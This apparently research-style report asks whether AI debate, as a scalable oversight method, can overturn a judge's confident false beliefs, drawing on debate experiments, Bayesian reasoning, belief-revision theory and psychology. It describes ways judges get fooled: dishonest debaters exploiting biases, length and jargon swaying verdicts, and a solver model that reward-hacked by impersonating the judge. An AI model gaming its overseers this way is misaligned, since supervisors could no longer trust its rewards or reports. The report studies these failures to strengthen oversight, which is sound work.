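# Whether AI debate can overturn a judge's confident false beliefs

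## How AI debate works and what it assumes about the judge

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the scheme. It is now one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, which is getting reliable supervision from people or models that know less than the system they supervise.

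The need for debate comes from how developers usually train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs they rate highly. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both alike. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Debate is one way to attempt that reduction, and it depends heavily on the final judgment being reliable. But people also get easy questions wrong, sometimes because they lack a fact and sometimes because they are sure of a false one. There is a fairly clear account of how debate helps in the first case, but it is much less clear that it helps at all in the second.

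### The game

In the 2018 protocol, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One model can play both sides, improving against copies of itself as Go programs do. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with.

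"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the debate stopped there. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer.

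The full case for any answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate shows the judge only one path through it. The idea is that when two strong opponents choose the path, how it ends is evidence about the whole tree.

The traveller in this story is ignorant but open-minded. They had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the expedited service, but they accepted each fact on hearing it. If they were instead certain, wrongly, that the passport office never expedites applications, Bob's true reply would sound like a lie, and Alice would have no reason to correct them.

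### The verdict as a training signal

Each verdict changes the debaters, since training makes the winning behaviour more likely next time. Random errors by the judge mostly add noise, but if the judge makes the same error every time, the debaters can learn to exploit it. Irving and colleagues also expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. That model will learn the humans' mistaken verdicts too.

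Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They tested debate on programming and logic problems, with a strong model proposing an answer and a weaker one judging it. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate made no difference.

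That study measured verdicts without training anything on them. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did the training. Their model solved mathematics problems, and the verdicts of a weaker judge, which they kept fixed throughout, supplied its reward. When the solver had no opponent, its reward climbed while its accuracy fell. It learned, among other things, to insert commentary impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. When they trained a critic alongside it, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held. (Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.)

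This is good evidence that an opponent protects a judge under training pressure, but it has two limitations. First, in early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think judge-hacking is the likely default unless the rules restrict the players. The second limitation is more relevant to this report. In a side experiment, they gave the critic the correct labels and rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic made slow progress, although the same model quickly became good at classifying solutions itself. They suspect the judge was noisy or stubborn.

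### The central claim

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They consider it empirical, so it may be true in some settings and false in others. The intuition is that a liar must defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to refute one part. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a picture and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a certain small patch is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that it shows a dog, so he must explain the patch, and he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom edge of the patch, and each new lie Bob tells has to fit more facts than the one before.

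If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such equilibria and stay near them, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. However, they know of no theory predicting that self-play will reliably converge, and Sornwanee (2026) observes in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* that the 2018 paper mentions that the game is zero-sum without formalising or analysing this.

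Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, with encouraging results. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few scattered pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, then took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. The dishonest debater's remaining wins clustered on 8 and 9, where it could exploit the judge's bias toward those digits. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that kept the honest debater from revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

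Human debates in natural language went less well. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran between people at OpenAI in late 2019, many of them on tricky physics problems. In theory, the honest debater can focus the debate on the flaw in a false argument, but the dishonest debater often dodged the question, pretended not to understand it, or changed the subject. The debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers tightened the rules, which helped with some of these problems but exposed new ones.

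More recently, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rhetoric in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. This probably overstates their usual effect, because the study kept only debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one AI judge. The result also does not refute the central claim, because an honest debater can use jargon too, but it does mean that something other than truth decided a fair number of cases.

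### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Researchers test whether a second debater helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one assigned answer, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In RLHF, too, a person who cannot check the facts deals with one expert who may be unreliable. Consultancy makes the unreliability explicit by assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

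The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, arguing about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the accuracy difference disappeared. Before 91% of the debates, the judge put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55%. The judges had never heard of the characters, so they had no false beliefs to correct. The ten-point gain is therefore evidence that debate helps judges who lack knowledge, but it is very little evidence about whether debate corrects false beliefs.

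Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried, but clearly beat a judge model answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. They noted that consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they also ran an open version in which the adviser picks its own answer. Judges found this adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their decisions risks amplifying the adviser's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges followed wrong choices much less often and right ones slightly less often.

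### What the theory needs from the judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, roughly one that stays practical as questions grow. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. With one unlimited adviser supplying an answer to check, it can solve problems in the larger class NP. With two unlimited opponents who alternate over many rounds and play perfectly, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length. For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half,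 and they repeat the process until one number remains, which the judge tests.

The result depends on that last test being correct. If the judge's test accepted 91 (7 times 13) as a prime, Alice could defend an inflated count at every step and win. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model has judges who are "limited but free of error". Later theorists have written protocols with proofs of correctness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes these protocols as constraining the debaters and specifying how the judge should evaluate their arguments, but they still depend on the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, describes systematic human error as a recognised weak point of debate. It explores the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which. Even this may not be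 enough, since trained debaters could steer towards those questions. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that the proofs also cover only debaters whose training has converged.

### When the judge already believes the false answer

Under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument from Bob can succeed once Alice has opened with a false statement that the judge already believes. The problem arises because a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, which keeps it short. Bob's best path may depend on premises that he and Alice both accept but the judge rejects, so Alice doesn't need to contest them. Irving and colleagues connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by its fit with one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. They expect strong debaters to learn to influence this bias, which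 would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm if it isn't.

In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, Amodei and Irving write that one possible fundamental limit is that human judges may be biased and "will believe whatever they want to believe". The paper proposes choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then testing whether the bias shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three.

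"AI safety via debate" uses its PSPACE argument to suggest that there is some threshold of judge performance beyond which, in practice, only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do. "The question is whether humans are above this threshold," the paper says, and it lists possible interventions in case they aren't, from majority votes to training the judges. It does not specify the threshold or how to measure it. The theorem covers only a judge who makes no mistakes, so it is a conjecture that there is a lower threshold real people might meet. There is also no reason to expect one threshold for all questions, since a traveller who compares beaches sensibly may still refuse to believe anything Bob tells them about passports.

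## Missing knowledge, confident error and entrenched error

The traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali could be uninformed or mistaken about passports in several ways, and Bob's chances of correcting them depend on which it is. They have a knowledge gap if they have never wondered how long it takes to get a passport, so they lack the relevant information and have no firm view. They have a confident false belief if they are 95% sure that the passport office never expedites applications, but would change their mind if they saw enough evidence. They have an entrenched belief if, when Bob mentions the two-week service, they conclude that he must be lying. The holder of an entrenched belief keeps it by giving up other beliefs first, such as their trust in Bob.

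An experimenter who asks only "Alaska or Bali?" before the debate may get the same answer from all of these judges. They differ in how they respond to evidence, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

### How much evidence a judge needs

Bayes' rule describes how a sound reasoner changes a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

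odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. If an argument has a ratio of 3, the judge would expect to hear an argument that good three times as often for a true answer as for a false one.

A judge with a knowledge gap might give each of two answers a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. One argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the true answer raises its odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the truthful debater wins.

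A judge who gives the true answer a 5% chance starts at odds of 1 to 19. The same argument moves the odds to 3 to 19, about 14%, so the truthful debater loses. Changing this judge's verdict takes evidence with a combined ratio above 19. Three independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each are enough, because their ratios multiply to 27, which brings the judge to 59%. Arguments are independent if, once you know which answer is true, hearing one doesn't change your chance of hearing the next. Three restatements of the same point aren't independent, so they count as one argument.

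But the opponent's replies weaken each of the truthful debater's arguments. If every reply cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5, the three ratios multiply to only about 3.4, and the judge ends at 15%. Changing the verdict would take eight arguments of that strength.

| Evidence for the truth | Judge who starts at 50% | Judge who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One argument with a ratio of 3 | 75% | 14% |
| Three independent arguments with a ratio of 3 | 96% | 59% |
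| The same three, each cut to 1.5 by a reply | 77% | 15% |
| Any number of arguments with a ratio of 1 | 50% | 5% |

The ratios are only illustrative, but they show that the same debate can lead one judge to the right verdict and another to the wrong one, even though both reason correctly. If the debate is scored only as a win or a loss, the truthful debater also gets no credit for moving the judge from 5% to 15%. The honest side can still eventually persuade such a judge if it has enough independent arguments whose ratios stay above 1 after the replies.

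### When an argument counts for nothing

In the last row of the table, the judge thinks Bob would praise the expedited service whether or not it exists. His praise is then equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the judge stays at 5% however many arguments Bob makes.

This suspicion is correct in many debate experiments. The researchers assign each debater an answer to defend, so the fact that a debater defends it is no evidence that it is true. A sensible judge can still learn from anything they can check, or from an opponent's failure to rebut a point that a capable opponent would have rebutted if it were false.

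Most judges will trust a debater to some degree. Suppose a judge thinks there is a probability *r* that the debater, Bob, makes a claim only when it is true, and that otherwise he makes it regardless. Bob is then certain to make the claim if it is true and makes it with probability 1 − *r* if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − *r*). That ratio is 2 for a judge who trusts Bob at 50% and 10 for one who trusts him at 90%. To overturn a belief held at 95%, Bob needs the judge's trust to be above about 95% as well. Making more claims doesn't help, because an unreliable Bob would have made those too.

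Hearing Bob's claim also changes how much the judge trusts him. If a judge trusts Bob at 80% and gives his claim a 5% chance of being true, then after hearing it they should raise the claim's probability to 21% and lower their trust in Bob to 17%. A neutral judge with the same initial trust should raise the claim's probability to 83% and lower their trust to 67%. So a judge who reasons correctly but starts out confidently wrong can conclude that the honest debater is probably a liar, and will then discount whatever he says next.

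This makes it hard to tell a confident belief from an entrenched one by watching a single debate, since both judges may end up distrusting Bob. When Bob surprises them, a judge who is confident but reasons soundly still gives weight to both possible explanations, that the claim is true and that Bob is unreliable, in proportion to how probable each was beforehand. A judge with an entrenched belief responds only by trusting Bob less, so their belief affects how they weigh the evidence as well as where they start.

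### Entrenchment in the theory of belief revision

The idea of entrenchment comes from belief revision, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates the problem with a database containing the statements that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. The bird turns out to be black, so a reasoner must give up at least one of the four statements, but logic alone does not settle which. Gärdenfors answers that some beliefs are more entrenched than others, and that the reasoner should give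 up the least entrenched first.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, a more entrenched belief is one that is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature explains many things, so it should usually survive a clash with a single reported fact. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson showed that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, if it meets five conditions, determines exactly which beliefs go when the reasoner has to give one up. The ranking doesn't require a numerical measure of entrenchment.

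Two of the five conditions matter for debaters. One is that a combination of beliefs is only as entrenched as its least entrenched member. Suppose the judge accepts Bob's premises, which together contradict the judge's false belief. The judge will drop whichever of these beliefs is least entrenched, so Bob succeeds only if the false belief is less entrenched than every premise. If one premise, such as "this leaflet is genuine", is weaker than the false belief, the judge can reject that premise instead. Bob may therefore do better with several short arguments than with one long one, since each extra premise gives the judge something else to reject.

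The other condition is that if one belief implies another, the implied belief is at least as entrenched. "The passport office never expedites anything" implies "the passport office won't expedite mine". The traveller can give up the first belief and keep the second, but not the reverse. So Bob might prove that the office expedited somebody's application last week and still lose the debate.

Confidence and entrenchment are different properties of a belief. Gärdenfors points out that even among beliefs to which a person gives the maximum probability, some matter more than others for planning and reasoning, so the person gives them up less easily. Someone may be certain that their train leaves at 9:14 and equally certain that departure boards are generally accurate. If the board shows 9:20, they will drop the first belief and keep the second.

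The reverse can happen too, but describing it requires the earlier model's probabilities, because AGM treats a belief as simply accepted or not. Suppose one judge is 95% sure of a falsehood but trusts Bob at 99%. Bob's word has a ratio of 100 for this judge, and raises their probability for the truth from 5% to 84%. Another judge is only 70% sure of the falsehood but thinks debaters will say anything, true or not, so Bob's word doesn't change their belief. The less confident judge is harder to correct, so asking judges how sure they are before a debate doesn't show how they will treat contrary evidence.

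The theory fits debate imperfectly because the reasoner in the AGM model always accepts new information and then makes room for it, whereas a judge listens to two people who contradict each other. One solution is to treat the new information as "Bob said that the office expedites applications", which the judge can accept while giving up their trust in Bob. Other papers change the theory. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Ferme and colleagues, 2001) constructs forms of revision in which the reasoner may refuse the new information. *Trust as a precursor to belief revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2018) puts the decision about trust before revision and lets trust depend on the subject, so a judge could take a debater's word on arithmetic but not on medicine.

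The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) notes that the importance of a belief may depend on context in ways that a single complete, consistent ordering misrepresents. I doubt anyone could write down a judge's entrenchment ordering and predict the verdict from it.

 

### Experiments that hid the text from the judge

The best-known evidence in favour of debate concerns knowledge gaps. Michael and colleagues ran debates about stories the judge had not read, using only hard questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Most readers got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but every reader got them right with unlimited time. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were genuine. By the end of an average debate the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story.

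In every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop. Judges scored higher for putting a high probability on the right answer, with a little deducted for each extra round. Each debater's score rose with the judge's final probability for their answer, so a debater gained from any shift toward that answer, even if they lost.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate against strong existing views or confirmation bias.

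Judges who start with a knowledge gap may still acquire a confident false belief during the debate. They got about 25 of the 154 human debates wrong, and in 29% of those errors the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. Judges also became overconfident as debates went on. When they finished at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round.

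Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question, with language models as the debaters. Each debate had three rounds and a transcript of at most 900 words. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones.

| Share of correct answers | Model judges | Human judges |
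|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one rated most convincing by another model that, like the judge, hadn't seen the story. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is some evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge has no view of their own.

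The 48% is roughly chance accuracy, so the model judges had almost nothing to unlearn. The verified quotations also removed the main way a judge can hold on to an entrenched belief, which is to distrust the source of the evidence against it. A judge who knows that a quotation is genuine doesn't have to trust the debater who supplied it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

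These results allow a rough comparison with the odds above. Verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates were right 84% of the time. If that accuracy is the same whichever answer is true, a verdict has a likelihood ratio of 84/16, or a little over 5. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were right 88% of the time, the ratio is about 7. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, the remaining 65% were right 94% of the time, a ratio of nearly 16. All of these fall short of the 19 needed to change the mind of someone who gives the truth a 5% probability. A protocol can therefore look very good with neutral judges and still produce too little evidence for a confident one. Debate might nonetheless succeed with such a judge, since some individual debates were surely more decisive than the average, and longer ones might be too.

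### Experiments with nothing hidden

If the judge can see everything the debaters see, the debaters' only possible advantage is better reasoning. This is closer to the situation of a person supervising a more capable AI, and it also means the judge can reach a wrong answer before the debate starts.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations on nine tasks with 128 questions each. On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On five, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, nobody had an article, and on the ninth, everyone could see the same images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and it and three weaker models served as judges.

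When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma7B. Judges did better still when they could read the article. On the five tasks with neither article nor images, GPT-3.5 improved with debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma7B did worse, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues regard the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, as the most informative.

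One of the five was TruthfulQA, an adversarial test of truthfulness. But the headline result compares average accuracy with and without debate, so it doesn't show what happened to the judges who would otherwise have got a question wrong, or how sure they were.

Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge both the problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract-reasoning puzzles, and measured success with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. Critics helped in three of five pairings of models, where debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points.

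Success depended on the critic's skill and on whether the judge checked the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust. In the successful pairings, judges had done some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the reviewed cases where they reached a correct verdict. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made the judge check less. In one of them, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% in consultancy to 16–31% in debate.

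That fits the account of trust given earlier. A judge learns very little from hearing "this program is wrong" from a critic who might say so regardless, but can run the critic's counterexample to get evidence that doesn't depend on the critic's honesty. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The gains also depended partly on wording, as a simpler prompt for the judge cut one of them from 14 points to 7.

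Both studies also found that later rounds contributed little. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without significantly affecting accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. One good argument is enough for a neutral judge, but a judge who starts with 5% credence in the correct answer needs several independent ones. If the later rounds mostly repeat the first, their likelihood ratios can't be multiplied together.

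### Correction rate and harm rate

Debate can change a judge's mind in either direction. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong judges who end up right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right judges who end up wrong. They determine the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × correction rate) − (share initially right × harm rate)

Suppose 40% of judges start out wrong. One form of debate corrects half of them but misleads a quarter of the judges who were right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. Another form corrects only one in eight of the wrong judges and misleads nobody, and accuracy also rises to 65%. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, even though the first form overturns four times as many false beliefs.

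Average accuracy can rise even when the debate contains no useful information. If 60% of judges start out wrong and the debate leaves every judge so confused that they pick one of the two answers at random, accuracy goes up from 40% to 50%. The two rates would both be 50%, which shows that judges were as likely to abandon a true answer as a false one.

Whether debate helps overall also depends on how many judges start out wrong, which varies with the questions. If debate corrects 50% of the judges who start out wrong and misleads 10% of those who start out right, it raises accuracy by 26 percentage points when 60% start out wrong. When only 10% do, it lowers accuracy by 4 points, because there are many more correct judges to mislead. A developer who tested debate on questions chosen for being widely misunderstood, then used it to train a model on ordinary ones, could make the training signal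 worse.

These rates would mean little in the hidden-text experiments, since a judge at 50% has no initial answer to correct. Measuring them requires recording what each judge believes beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and counted reversals in both directions.

Even then, the rates reflect only verdicts. A judge whose probability for the correct answer rises from 5% to 15% and a judge who doesn't move at all both count as uncorrected, although more evidence might persuade the first and probably wouldn't persuade the second. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs each judge's probabilities before and after the debate, and preferably some measure of how much they trusted each debater.

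## How people revise beliefs they are sure of

Psychologists have measured people's beliefs before and after they saw contrary evidence, and have also asked them to rate that evidence. The two results often conflict. People rate an argument poorly because they dislike its conclusion, but still move some way towards that conclusion. Both measurements matter for AI debate because a judge's verdict is partly a rating of the arguments and partly a report of what the judge now believes.

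### Rating arguments against one's own side

Belief bias is easiest to see in logic problems. People often accept the argument "Flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" because they already know that roses are flowers. The argument is invalid, which becomes obvious when "roses" is replaced with "dogs".

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, looked for the same bias in the kind of arguments people see on social media. They measured how strongly each participant believed eight claims, then had participants rate arguments about such claims. Some arguments gave evidence that strongly supported the conclusion, and others were deliberately bad. Participants' prior beliefs affected the ratings more than argument quality did. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs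 play a larger role*, lists one successful replication. In that experiment, people again preferred arguments that agreed with them, but they also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority.

In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. A debater who contradicts the judge therefore has to overcome the judge's own counterarguments as well as the opponent's.

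Some of this extra scrutiny is reasonable. Bayes' rule implies that someone with good grounds for a belief should expect an argument against it to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. But the habit protects false beliefs as well as true ones. If the judge has to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing, as Irving and colleagues suggested, any bias in the judge's ratings also biases the reward.

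### Mixed evidence and polarization

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the classic experiment on how people take in evidence from both sides. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing and its methods better, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. Participants also reported that their beliefs had shifted further in the direction they already leaned, so the two groups seemed to be further apart after seeing the same evidence.

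If people generally responded like this, debate would have a serious problem, because it presents mixed evidence by design. Biased assimilation has held up well in later work, but the evidence for polarization is much weaker. One problem is that Lord and colleagues relied on people's own reports of how far their views had moved. Someone who has just found flaws in the other side's study may feel surer but still give the same answers as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found substantial biased assimilation. They found polarization in reported change on capital punishment, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme views. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separates people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had no view and formed one. Only the first group had polarized in the worrying sense,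 and the paper concludes that this kind of polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome".

Another problem is that everyone in the 1979 experiment read one study on each side. Without a comparison group that read something else, there was no way to measure the effect of either study. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with nearly 700 people, but randomly varied how many of the two reports favoured deterrence and how many opposed it. They also asked people before and after, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that capital punishment reduces crime.

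*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) gives estimates in its appendix of how far people changed their views on whether the death penalty deters crime after reading research reports. Each report against deterrence moved conservatives 0.50 points towards doubt and liberals 0.18. Each report in favour moved liberals 0.30 points towards belief and conservatives 0.11, though the conservatives' shift was too small to distinguish from zero. When the evidence was against deterrence, people with extreme initial attitudes moved about as far as moderates (0.31 points and 0.24). The shifts were small, but no group moved away from the evidence on average.

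### The backfire effect

Polarization is a response to mixed evidence. The backfire effect would be stranger, because a plain correction would leave the person believing the falsehood more firmly than before. Nyhan and Reifler published the best-known example in 2010. Their participants read a mock news article with a real quotation in which President Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction from the Duelfer Report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons. According to *Nudges in a post-truth world*, conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who hadn't read it.

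A judge who reacted like this would be worse than a stubborn one. Every true statement from the honest debater would push the judge further toward the false belief, so the debater would do best to say nothing.

The backfire effect has mostly failed to replicate. Nyhan and Reifler ran their original experiment in 2005, and when they repeated it in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives as intended. According to *Processing political misinformation*, they suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war by then. That paper's own two experiments found no such backfire either. In the largest test, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely, and no correction triggered it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeats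 a 2017 experiment in which corrections had appeared to strengthen false beliefs about vaccines. The results largely supported the prediction that corrections would reduce those beliefs.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in two more experiments. In one, about 1,100 people watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage, then gave the hourly minimum they wanted. The table shows the videos' estimated effect on that amount, adjusted for people's earlier answers.

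| Group | Videos for a higher minimum wage | Videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +$1.51 | −$1.38 |
| Independents | +$1.22 | −$1.04 |
| Republicans | +$0.80 | −$1.05 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the argument, by broadly similar amounts, though Democrats still wanted a higher minimum wage than Republicans. Guess and Coppock later issued eight corrections to the published article, none of which changes its conclusions. Policy preferences aren't false beliefs, since a preferred wage can't be scored as right or wrong. But one would hope for the same pattern in judges, because the side a person started on didn't reverse the effect of the evidence.

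The third experiment is less reassuring. About 2,100 people saw a graph in which states with strict gun laws had either more gun crime or less. The graph with more gun crime cut support for stricter laws by 16 percentage points among people who considered the issue moderately important, but by only about 1 point, a statistically insignificant change, among those who considered it very important. Similarly, people whose earlier answers on gun control had been mixed shifted by 10 points, while those whose answers had all pointed the same way didn't move. The only hint of backlash came from people who cared little about gun control, and it disappeared once Guess and Coppock adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

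So evidence that doesn't backfire can still fall far short of correcting a belief. People with firm, consistent views on guns behaved roughly as the theory of entrenchment predicts. A single graph gave them little reason to give up a position that fitted their other beliefs, so a debater who needed to change their minds would have lost.

### Confident errors and trusted feedback

Research on memory, however, suggests that people are more likely to correct an error they were sure of than one they had guessed at. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions, say how sure they are of each answer, see the correct answers, and take another test later. Butterfield and Metcalfe reported this tendency in 2001 and called it the hypercorrection effect. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on learning, cites ten papers on it.

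The usual explanation is surprise. People remember being wrong when they expected to be right, and several theories of learning predict that people learn most when their expectations were furthest off. According to the review, telling people they are wrong helps little unless they also get the right answer. This suggests that an honest debater should argue against the judge's false belief and also explain what is true instead.

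These experiments may not show that confidence makes debate judges easier to correct, because the correction comes from the experimenter, whom participants have no reason to doubt, and nobody argues back. In *Memory and truth*, 24 participants received true feedback after some errors and a false answer presented as the truth after others. The correlation between participants' original confidence in an error and their later giving the answer from the feedback was 0.26 for true feedback and 0.40 for false feedback, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference wasn't significant, and the sample was small, but hypercorrection occurred even when the feedback was false.

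Whether people revise a confident belief depends on whether they trust the source of the correction. People probably trust an experimenter who gives them the answers to quiz questions enough to abandon even a confident answer. A judge probably won't trust a debater that much, because the opponent is calling the debater a liar. If an outside authority could tell the judge which debater was right, the debate would be unnecessary.

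The errors are also confidently held but not entrenched. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia can accept that it is Canberra while giving up almost nothing else they believe.

### AI dialogues with conspiracy believers

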